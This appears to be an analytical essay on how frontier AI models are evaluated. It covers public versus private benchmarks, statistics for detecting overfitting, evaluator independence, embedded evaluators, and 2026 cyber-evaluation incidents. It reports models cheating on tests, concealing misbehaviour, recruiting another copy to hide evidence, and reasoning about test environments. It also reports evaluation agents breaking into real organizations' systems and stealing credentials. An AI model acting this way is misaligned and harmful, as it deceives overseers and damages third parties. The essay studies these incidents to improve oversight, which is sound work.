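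METR concluded that agents in February and March 2026 could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have made it robust against a serious effort to shut it down. It expected this to change substantially in the coming months. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR argues that reviewing companies periodically is a much more promising way than testing one model at its release to assess misalignment, the risk that models pursue goals their developers don't want.

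Periodic reviews can miss new models. The Frontier Risk Report covered four weeks and came out two months later, when the companies may already have been using newer models. METR tentatively planned the next round for late 2026. A company could build and release a model between reviews, so tests before each release are still useful for checking whether a particular model needs stronger safeguards.

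### Questions that a pre-deployment test can't settle

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol argues that Sol's obvious misbehavior was reassuring in one respect, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model cheating and concealing things and would probably catch more serious problems too. OpenAI also says it avoids training models to make their reasoning look good, which could teach them to hide their intentions. It also told METR about internal incidents.

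If the next model behaves much better, its training may have removed the bad behavior or taught the model to avoid detection. An evaluator who gets only the finished model could see equally clean transcripts in both cases. METR considers the second possibility plausible because the incidents OpenAI reported included attempts to have another copy of the model conceal evidence, and because Sol reasoned a good deal about METR's test environment.

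METR claims that a traditional test before release can't show whether good behavior means a model has no problem or is hiding one, and that finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. This argument can seem impossible to refute, since it treats bad behavior as evidence of a problem and good behavior as possible evidence of a hidden one, but training records could help distinguish the two explanations. For instance, a sudden drop in alarms from the developer's monitors would be less reassuring if the developer had repeatedly penalized the model for misbehavior they detected than if it had never used them in training.

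METR got deeper access of this kind at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026, but it was instead studying how fast Anthropic was improving its models and how much of that speed came from using AI. It interviewed staff and saw data on training, computing power and the results of unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI, also with great uncertainty.

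Testing a single model before its release couldn't have answered this question, because an evaluator needs results from a series of models and has to rule out other causes, such as faster growth in computing power. Access also helped METR judge how strong each piece of evidence was. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because the employees had put little thought into their answers and speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

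Readers did not see most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, because Anthropic removed it. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. He also said that METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions. Even with the full evidence, researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret some of it.

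## What happens when the same models take public and private tests

If training on published tasks inflates a model's score, the model should do worse on private tasks that are equally hard. An evaluator can check for this by running several models on both kinds of test. CAISI did this in April 2026 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and three American models.

### Eight months behind, or two

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields: cyber security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It committed to the list before it had any results. On each agent benchmark, every model had the same simple scaffold and token cap. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro with DeepSeek's recommended settings and checked its set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

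CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about 8 months earlier. But on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, the model looked about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about 2 months old.

The six-month gap between these estimates doesn't measure overfitting, because the two sets of benchmarks differ in more than whether they are public. DeepSeek could choose which scores to publish after seeing them. This can make a model look better even if no task has leaked, just as reporting only the best of many variants can. CAISI's estimate also relies mostly on public benchmarks. Of its nine, only PortBench and the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2 are not public.

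Some commentators also treated CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult hacking challenges, as private, but CAISI calls it public in its July assessment of GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4 Pro was further behind on this test than on any other in the suite, with 32 percent against 71 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so a large gap can appear on a public test too. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from only some of the challenges.

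The models had equal token caps but different costs. CAISI found that GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model close enough to DeepSeek V4 Pro in ability and price for a useful cost comparison. On tasks that both models solved, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 percent less to 41 percent more than GPT-5.4 mini's. A customer who compares models at equal cost may therefore get a slightly different result.

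### How CAISI combines the scores

The 8-month estimate depends on item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is at the same time, so that a right answer to a hard question is better evidence of ability than a right answer to an easy one. CAISI treats models as students and tasks as questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of success is

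p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time.

The odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty, δ, cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities. CAISI reports ability on a scale like chess Elo ratings, where every 400 points multiply the odds by ten. GPT-5.5 had 1260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800, a gap of 460, so their odds ratio is 10^(460/400), or about 14 to 1.

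An odds ratio of 14 produces different leads in percentage points depending on how hard the tasks are. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a certain kind of task half the time, the formula predicts that GPT-5.5 solves it 93 percent of the time, a lead of 43 points. If DeepSeek solves it 90 percent of the time, the formula predicts 99 percent for GPT-5.5, a lead of 9 points. So it's safer to compare odds than percentage points when two tests differ in difficulty.

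CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, some older than the nine in its main table. It weighted the five fields equally, then compared DeepSeek V4 Pro's ability with the abilities and release dates of leading American models.

The formula assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability, but benchmarks often measure a mixture of abilities. Ai2, an AI research institute, found that scores on WMDP, which tests dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cyber security, are more closely related to general reasoning than to safety. CAISI's own results are also hard to reconcile with the assumption. In July, Claude Opus 4.8 did better than GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified and much worse on PortBench, although the formula predicts that the more able model will score higher on both. CAISI says it chose this version of the method because it is simple and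 predicts results well.

### SWE-bench Verified and PortBench

CAISI ran a public and a private software engineering test for agents on the same models. In the private test, PortBench, the agent has to rewrite a command-line tool (a program used by typing commands) in another programming language. The grader then runs hidden test cases on the new version.

On the public test, SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.5 scored 81 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74 percent. Their odds of success were about 4.3 and 2.8, so the odds ratio was 1.5. On the private test, PortBench, they scored 78 and 44 percent, for an odds ratio of 4.5. Based on the standard errors that CAISI published in July, the 95 percent confidence intervals are roughly 1.1 to 2.2 for the public ratio and 2.7 to 7.7 for the private one, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the ratios.

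We would expect this pattern if DeepSeek had overfitted SWE-bench Verified, but GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model, shows it too. It scored 73 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 41 percent on PortBench, so GPT-5.5's advantage over it grew from 1.6 to 5.1. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 mini on both tests. If the wider gap on PortBench proved that DeepSeek had overfitted the public test, it would prove the same about GPT-5.4 mini.

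Both models may have benefited from familiarity with the projects in SWE-bench Verified. When Chen and colleagues disguised those projects, GPT-5.4 mini scored 11 points lower and DeepSeek-v4-Flash, another model in the V4 series, scored 6 points lower. GPT-5.4 mini is therefore an imperfect control. Still, the comparison is not evidence that DeepSeek's public score was more inflated than that of a similarly able American model.

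The gap could also widen without any overfitting, because faulty tasks may cap scores on SWE-bench Verified too low to show how far ahead GPT-5.5 is. By the earlier estimate, about 82 of its 500 tasks are faulty, which would limit an honest agent to about 83.6 percent. If neither model could pass a faulty task, GPT-5.5 solved about 97 percent of the sound tasks and DeepSeek V4 Pro about 89 percent. The odds ratio would then be about 4.0, close to the 4.5 on PortBench.

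That calculation depends heavily on the exact ceiling. At 86 percent instead of 83.6, the ratio would be only 2.6. Opus 4.8 scored 87.1 percent in July, so at least one model must have passed some of the supposedly faulty tasks, perhaps from memory. But a ceiling could plausibly explain much of the difference between the two tests.

The spread of task difficulty also affects the odds ratio. The formula's constant ratio applies to individual tasks, and averaging over easy and hard tasks usually makes the ratio smaller. If half of a benchmark's tasks were so easy that both models solved them and the other half so hard that neither did, both models would score 50 percent, for an odds ratio of 1, even if one were far more able.

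Or the two tests may require different skills. Fixing a bug may mean changing only a few lines, while porting a program means reproducing all of its behavior. GPT-5.5 could be better at long rewrites.

The odds for PortBench are only illustrative, because the benchmark gives partial credit. CAISI reports the percentage of hidden test cases that the new program passes. An agent could score 44 percent by porting 44 percent of the tools perfectly and failing completely on the rest, or by passing 44 percent of the test cases for every tool. Odds of success make sense in the first case but have no clear meaning in the second, where the agent never finishes a port. CAISI left PortBench out of its cost comparison because its method couldn't yet handle partial credit.

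### GLM-5.2 and the choice of reference model

In July 2026 CAISI published the same kind of assessment for GLM-5.2. Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability fell roughly between Claude Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier.

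The table combines the results from May and July. A ratio above 1 means GPT-5.5 had better odds than the model in that row.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) | GPT-5.5's odds ratio, public | GPT-5.5's odds ratio, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 43.8% | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% | 1.6 | 5.1 |
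| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6% | 80.1% | 0.5 | 0.9 |

GLM-5.2 shows almost the same pattern as DeepSeek. But every other model in the table, Chinese or American, also does worse relative to GPT-5.5 on the private test than on the public one. So the pattern may have as much to do with GPT-5.5 as with the other models. GPT-5.5 may be unusually good at porting programs, or its SWE-bench Verified score may be less inflated than theirs.

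The conclusion changes if we use Opus 4.8 as the reference. Its odds of success were 2.4 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's on SWE-bench Verified and 2.0 times on PortBench, so DeepSeek was slightly closer to it on the private test. Opus 4.8 may have overfitted the public test too, or it may be relatively weak at porting. Two benchmarks aren't enough to separate these explanations.

The use of private tests also can't fully explain why CAISI's view of GLM-5.2 differs from Z.ai's. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored about 4 points below Opus 4.6 even on SWE-bench Verified, which is public. Differences in scaffolds, budgets and choice of benchmarks probably account for some of the disagreement.

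CAISI's next assessment of a Chinese model covered only hacking. For *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes tested Moonshot AI's new model on the public benchmark ExploitBench and on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 didn't achieve the most serious kind of exploit on any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20.

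On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and finished the whole attack in one run out of ten. GLM-5.2 averaged step 11, and the strongest American models averaged 28.5. The models were in the same order on both tests, so there is no sign that Kimi K3 had an advantage on the public one. But the tests are very different, and the institutes didn't report a PortBench score. Small differences between reports should also be treated with caution, since CAISI's own assessment earlier that month had put GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score at 21.4 percent.

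Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives an outside estimate similar to CAISI's 8 months, using an Epoch AI index to compare GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, with closed models. This supports the view that open-weight models are more than 2 months behind, although it covers only hacking and a later model than the one CAISI tested.

### A private test that nobody else can run

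Critics object that only CAISI can run PortBench. Outsiders can't check whether its hidden tests reject correct programs, whether the tasks favor certain models, or whether the agents exploited a fault in the grader. This matters because PortBench is CAISI's main evidence for a wide gap in software engineering. The gap is small on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks anyone can check.

CAISI has answered part of this objection. It fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, which prevented selective reporting, and reproduced published scores, which made incorrect settings unlikely. For GLM-5.2, it matched Z.ai's results on GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026, a public mathematics test. But these steps can't reveal a fault in PortBench itself.

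In May, CAISI promised to publish a detailed description of PortBench. The July assessment added the scoring rule but not the promised detail. Critics may have to wait a long time for it, because the center has since stopped releasing its regular assessments. Congress began asking why in August, according to the Associated Press in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

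Some developers also had more opportunity than others to see the private tasks. CAISI ran the Chinese models on servers it controlled, but accessed OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services. If either company had kept PortBench's text and trained on it, the Chinese models would look further behind than they are. There is no evidence that this happened.

### Public and commercial tasks in SWE-Bench Pro

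CAISI compared two different benchmarks, while Scale AI built public and private sets for a single benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The public tasks come from open-source projects, and the commercial tasks come from private code that Scale obtained from startups. Scale publishes the scores on the commercial tasks but not the code.

When Scale introduced the benchmark in 2025, the leading models did worse on the commercial set than on the public one. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each solved a little under a quarter of the public tasks and roughly 15 to 18 percent of the commercial ones. This comparison is better evidence than one between SWE-bench Verified and PortBench, because in both the public and commercial sets the agent has to repair or extend an existing program.

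The sets still aren't equivalent. A startup's code may have less documentation, more unusual conventions or harder bugs than a popular open-source project, and any of these would lower a model's score even if it hadn't memorized the public tasks. A model may also know the open-source projects well from training, even if it has never seen the particular fixes. These differences make the commercial score hard to interpret for a researcher who wants to know whether models memorized the public tasks, but it is still the more relevant score for a company that wants an agent to work on its own private code.

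Looking up answers could also contribute to the difference between public and private scores, since private code has no published fix to find. Opus 4.8 scored 14 points lower on the public set in Cursor's restricted run, which used the same tasks. An evaluator would have to stop agents from retrieving public fixes before measuring how much of the difference comes from training.

### METR's time horizons with private tasks only

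METR's time horizon suite also mixes public and private tasks. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025) tested whether the public tasks had made progress look faster. Its pseudonymous author had written one of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplies most of METR's longer tasks.

METR labels each HCAST task by how much of it is public. A task counts as fully private if only METR has seen and used it. Other labels cover tasks whose problem is online, tasks whose solution is online too, and tasks whose solution looks especially easy to memorize. The labels are based only on what METR knows and, as abstractapplic points out, METR would have no way to know if a contributor had reused an idea from a private task elsewhere.

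The trend in METR's full data suggested that models would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks before 2030. When abstractapplic kept only the fully private HCAST tasks, the date moved to mid-2039. Among models from GPT-4o onward, the same restriction moved the date from before 2028 to mid-2032. Taken at face value, these results would mean that public tasks had greatly exaggerated the rate of progress.

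Megan Kinniment of METR replied that the filter had mostly removed the easiest tasks. All the tasks that take a person less than a minute come from SWAA, an unpublished collection that METR wrote, and abstractapplic had removed everything outside HCAST, including SWAA. Models from before 2023 then failed every remaining task, so they had no measurable time horizon, and the trend could cover only about two years of models instead of six.

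Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the METR paper, estimated how much this reduced precision. Only 32 of the paper's 170 tasks were fully private HCAST tasks. Since random error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, using 32 makes it about √(170/32), or 2.3, times larger. Fitting a line to a third of the original period makes the error in its slope another three times larger. Together, these changes make the error about 6.9 times larger than in METR's paper.

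Kwa then analyzed the private tasks himself. When he left out SWAA and RE-Bench (METR's AI research tasks), the 80 percent confidence interval for the month-long milestone ran from early 2026 to mid-2047. Among private tasks that take less than an hour, it was hard to tell whether longer ones were more difficult, as the method assumes. When he put SWAA back, the time horizon doubled roughly every eight months, close to the result in METR's paper.

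abstractapplic accepted the criticism and repeated the analysis with SWAA included. The estimate moved from mid-2039 to mid-2030, only about half a year later than with all the tasks. For models since GPT-4o it moved to mid-2029, about two years later than with all the tasks.

The corrected result gives little support to the idea that public tasks created METR's trend. There are too few private tasks to rule out a smaller effect, and abstractapplic has a good reason to expect one. Later models can only have seen more of the public material than earlier models, which would raise their scores more and make the trend too steep. The analysis used models from early 2025 and before, so it can't show whether newer models benefit more from published tasks.

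### How to isolate overfitting

In all these comparisons, the private tasks also differ from the public ones in other ways. An evaluator can avoid this by writing one large pool of new tasks, checking that they work, and choosing at random which half to publish. Random choice makes the halves equally difficult on average, and a trial with people or existing models can confirm that they are similarly difficult. Every model should get the same scaffold, tools, grader and budget on both halves, with no way to look up the published answers.

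The evaluator also needs models from before and after publication. A model that finished training before then can't have learned from the published half, so any difference in its scores must come from chance or from a remaining difference in difficulty. The evaluator can measure that difference and subtract it from the result for a newer model. In the terms of item response theory, a newer model's chance of solving a published task becomes

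p = σ(θ − δ + γ),

where γ is the extra help it gets from publication. On private tasks, and for older models, γ is zero.

Suppose an older model solves 40 percent of the published half and 38 percent of the private half. Its odds of success are about 1.09 times as high on the published tasks, so those tasks seem slightly easier. A newer model solves 70 percent of the published half and 60 percent of the private half, for a ratio of about 1.56. Dividing 1.56 by 1.09 gives an estimate of 1.43 for e^γ, which means publication would have raised the newer model's odds by about 43 percent. Memorized answers can't explain the newer model's 22-point lead on the private half, but practice on the published half could explain part of it, because the two halves contain the same kind of task.

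This design therefore detects memorized tasks and solutions, but not training on similar tasks, which would raise both scores. To detect that, the evaluator needs another private set that tests the same ability in a different form. For instance, a benchmark of bug fixes in open-source Python projects could have a companion set of bug fixes in other languages and in private companies' code. The evaluator would again use the older models' scores to measure how much harder the companion set is.

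If all four scores in the example above had independent errors, an evaluator would need about 520 tasks in each half for a 95 percent confidence interval for γ to exclude zero. Because both models attempt the same tasks, some of the error should cancel out, so a smaller set might be enough. But with 20 or 30 private tasks, an evaluator could detect only a very large effect.

CAISI could run a small version with PortBench by publishing a random half of the tasks and keeping the rest private. It already has scores for several models from before publication, and it can rerun DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 at any time because it has their weights. Outsiders could also inspect the published tasks for faults, which would give them some idea of how well CAISI built the private ones.

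## Whether outsiders can trust a private result

Only CAISI can run PortBench, so nobody else can check its result for DeepSeek V4 Pro by repeating the test. Most private evaluations have this problem. Readers have to judge the result by who ran the test, what terms the evaluator and developer agreed to, and how much the evaluator has disclosed.

### What OpenAI could block in METR's report

METR began its report on GPT-5.6 Sol with a note about its independence. OpenAI had shared sensitive information under a non-disclosure agreement, and its communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it.

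METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that this review would check for confidential information and wouldn't cover conclusions about safety. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions or tone. METR was also free to publish anything based only on public information. But OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

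The report's content supports METR's account. It includes the highest cheating rate METR had detected in a public model and mentions that Sol concealed misbehavior. OpenAI would have had reason to remove both findings if it had used the review to protect its image.

Letting developers block reports can still mislead the public, even if nobody edits the reports. Suppose evaluators write ten reports, three of them alarming, and developers block two of those three. Readers then see eight reports, one of them alarming, and may think one model in eight is worrying instead of three in ten. There is no sign that OpenAI has blocked a METR report, but if it had, the agreement might have kept METR from telling anyone.

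METR considers it reasonable for developers to check reports for trade secrets, and it wanted to try this kind of evaluation before adding the complications of formal oversight. An evaluator who refused such terms might not get the raw reasoning and incident reports that OpenAI gave METR. METR also disclosed the terms in its report, while readers of the first FrontierMath results didn't know that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

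### Private tasks with a public design

Truong and colleagues argue that evaluators should keep a test's content private but publish its design. Outsiders could then notice if, for example, a supposed test of general intelligence consists mostly of programming. They compare five tests and find that none fits the proposal perfectly.

| Test | What stays private | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
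| SAT | Questions in current use | Specifications, reasons for the design, and studies of how well scores predict college grades |
| NIST's face recognition tests | The images, often even after the test | Test protocols, error rates, and analyses of demographic bias |
| SEAL, Scale AI's leaderboards | Tasks and scoring thresholds | Broad task categories and a general account of the method |
| Chatbot Arena | Upcoming prompts, because users keep writing new ones | The scoring formula, the rules and voting data |
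| HELM, Stanford's collection of language model tests | Almost nothing, apart from some medical items | Prompts, model outputs, scoring code and known limitations |

The SAT comes closest to the proposal. The College Board, which runs it, can check whether students with high scores later do well in college. An evaluator could check whether agents with high PortBench scores do better at real programming work. That would require data from companies that use the agents, and newer models might replace the tested ones before the study finished. Without such a study, a published design shows what the evaluator intended but gives little evidence that the test works.

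NIST's face recognition tests have a strong reputation, although Truong and colleagues rate their design as only moderately public. That reputation may come as much from NIST's neutrality and its policy of letting any company enter as from how much of the design is public. If so, an evaluator with a stake in the result won't earn the same trust by publishing its design.

Scale AI has a stake in the results of its SEAL evaluations because it sells training data to AI developers. It describes its general method, has experts write the tasks, and excludes models that may have seen the prompts. But if its training data resembles its test tasks, its customers' models may have an advantage even if no test question leaks. To check for this, readers would need to know not only what SEAL measures, but also which developers bought data from Scale and how similar that data was to the test.

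Chatbot Arena's prompts change constantly, so developers can't memorize them in advance. They can still optimize for the public scoring formula, or test many versions and publish only the best. Truong and colleagues conclude that evaluators should protect the scoring and reporting rules as well as the prompts. But evaluators should respond to selective reporting with more openness.

The proposal is also unclear about whether graders should be public. It treats the rules for marking and combining answers as content, which should be private, but elsewhere includes scoring criteria in the design, which should be public. For agent tests, evaluators could settle this by publishing the grading software that all tasks share and hiding only what would reveal a particular answer.

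### The case for publishing everything

Some people reject any secrecy because, as Truong and colleagues summarize their view, hiding part of an evaluation can conceal bias, prevents others from reproducing the result, and favors whoever has special access. They think evaluators should deal with contamination by continually adding new tasks instead.

The history of two benchmarks supports this view. Outsiders found the broken tasks and leaked answers in SWE-Bench Pro because they could read it. FrontierMath's problems are mostly secret, and more than a year passed before Epoch AI corrected or removed 42 percent of them.

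Secrecy may also put some developers at a disadvantage. Truong and colleagues cite theoretical work in which people can infer a hidden scoring rule by sharing information, which gives well-connected groups an advantage. By the same reasoning, a company that submits dozens of models to a hidden test could learn more about it than a university team that submits one.

But a newly published task stays new only briefly, so evaluators who publish everything need a constant and expensive supply of new ones.

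Some material is also dangerous to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The first reason applies to a realistic test of whether an agent can attack a power company, since the solution would be a guide for attackers. HELM withholds some medical items to protect patients' privacy.

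These replies justify hiding tasks while they are in use, but not forever. An evaluator could publish each task set after retiring it, so that outsiders could look for faults and recalculate the old scores. Any corrections would come too late to affect a model's release, but evaluators would probably take more care if they knew that others would eventually read their work.

### What evaluators can disclose without spoiling a test

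CAISI learned from other evaluators' transcripts that it had been running SWE-bench Verified differently from them. CAISI's agents had internet access and theirs didn't, and the benchmark's documentation didn't specify a preferred setting. Published transcripts were useful again when people discovered that agents could find fixes in the version history. Because the SWE-bench repository stores transcripts of leaderboard entries, researchers could assess how much this had affected the rankings, which they couldn't have done from the scores alone.

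A private evaluator can't publish every transcript without revealing its tasks. CAISI suggests publishing data on a representative subset and keeping the rest hidden. Choosing the subset at random would be best, since an evaluator who picks the examples may pick the ones that work well. If 10 percent of a large set of tasks are faulty, a random sample of 20 has an 88 percent chance of including at least one faulty task. If only 1 percent are faulty, the chance is 18 percent. The evaluator has to replace the tasks it publishes, so a larger sample means more work.

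The settings reveal much less about the tasks. An evaluator can usually publish the scaffold, the list of tools, the general rules in the prompt, the limits on internet access, and the budget. OpenAI recommends that reports also specify which claim the evaluation was designed to support. The same run could be described as "the agent failed on a simple scaffold with 2 million tokens" or "the model can't do this", but the first claim is much narrower.

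Evaluators can also explain how they looked for cheating. CAISI recommends disclosing the review method even when the transcripts are confidential. Useful details include how many transcripts the evaluator reviewed, whether people or models read them, and how often the reviewers missed known cases. A report of no cheating is weak evidence if the evaluator read only 50 of 10,000 transcripts.

An evaluator can commit to a set of tests before seeing any results, as CAISI did for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The evaluator could let others verify this by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the task files. Changing the files would change the code, but nobody could reconstruct the tasks from it. Once the evaluator published the retired tasks, anyone could recalculate the code and confirm that the evaluator hadn't swapped tasks to get a different result. The tasks could still be bad.

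All of this helps only if the evaluator describes its setup accurately, and in 2026 some evaluators found they had been wrong about their own tests.

### Private tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the hosting site Hugging Face while attempting a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's controls on what the agents could reach outside the test had failed. According to Fortune (2026), its monitoring didn't alert the researchers running the evaluation, and OpenAI learned of the breach only a week after it happened.

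Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that around the end of May, an internal OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack first, on July 16. OpenAI didn't realize that its own agents were responsible until July 20, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already canceled them. OpenAI (2026) announced its role the next day, July 21, and published a full technical report on August 26. About eight weeks passed between the first signs inside OpenAI and its first public statement.

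Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and reported the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six of the runs, Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. The security company Irregular supplied the environment for the tests. Anthropic's prompt told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

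The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic began its review on July 23, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and identified the three incidents the next day. On July 27, it notified Irregular and two of the organizations but couldn't immediately reach the third. It published its account on July 30, a week after starting the review, but some incidents had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two organizations it reached hadn't detected anything either.

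Axios reports that Meta also disclosed that its model hacked real systems during pre-release testing. An earlier ITPro story, linked in the outlet's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, traced incidents involving Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to "misconfigurations" at Irregular. A mistake at one outside company can affect every developer that relies on it.

AISI's case was different because it had deliberately given its agents live internet access, and the likely fault was in its instructions.

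Outsiders couldn't have caught any of these faults in advance. They didn't have AISI's instructions or OpenAI's internal alerts. If Anthropic had published its settings, it would have told readers, wrongly, that the internet was off, because it believed that itself. Publishing the test wouldn't have helped much either, because the fault was in how particular machines were connected, and anyone else running the test would have used different ones.

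Publishing a sample of transcripts afterwards probably wouldn't have revealed the Anthropic incidents. A reader of 1,000 transcripts chosen at random from the 141,006 would have had about a 4 percent chance of seeing at least one of the six, and a reader of 10,000 would have had about a 36 percent chance.

Someone with access to the machines could have tested the connections before the runs. Anthropic says that such a test, and monitoring the logs while the agents worked, could have exposed the problem sooner. This is a practical reason to let outside evaluators work inside a company.

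### Evaluators inside the companies

The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was a research model that OpenAI hadn't intended to release, so a conventional pre-release test would have missed it. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that evaluators need the same access as employees because such problems begin much earlier in development.

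Giving outsiders access might not have been enough, though. OpenAI's staff saw the warning signs in May and June, but the evaluation continued. An outsider might have been more willing to report them, but someone at OpenAI would still have had to act on the report.

In September 2026, Anthropic and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both pledged to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside researchers working within a company for a sustained period. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

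Anthropic says an evaluator shouldn't own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially. Accenture may meet that standard, since it has many other customers. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture's work for Anthropic is hard to reconcile with that stricter standard.

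OpenAI announced its first four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a research lab that studies AI behavior), and Goodfire (which studies the internal workings of models).

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
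| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and grader gaming | Six weeks on site, with models, documents and staff that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | Problems that arise during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

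Apollo's terms are better than those of METR's Sol report in one important way. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can then tell readers how the removal affects its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work essential.

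Information from employees is more restricted. Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Readers would then know that something was missing, but perhaps not whether it was serious.

OpenAI also decides in advance which employees the assessors may speak to. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations.

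Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it described as violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

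Mowshowitz welcomes the program because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it doesn't fulfill Altman's promise of employee-level access. Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI, makes a similar criticism in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed. The assessments still have some value, but an assessor can't vouch for anything it wasn't allowed to examine.

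A small team may be unable to make full use of generous access. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that METR's six people can't audit Anthropic, pointing out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Mother Jones reports that three outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face breach had six days at OpenAI and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

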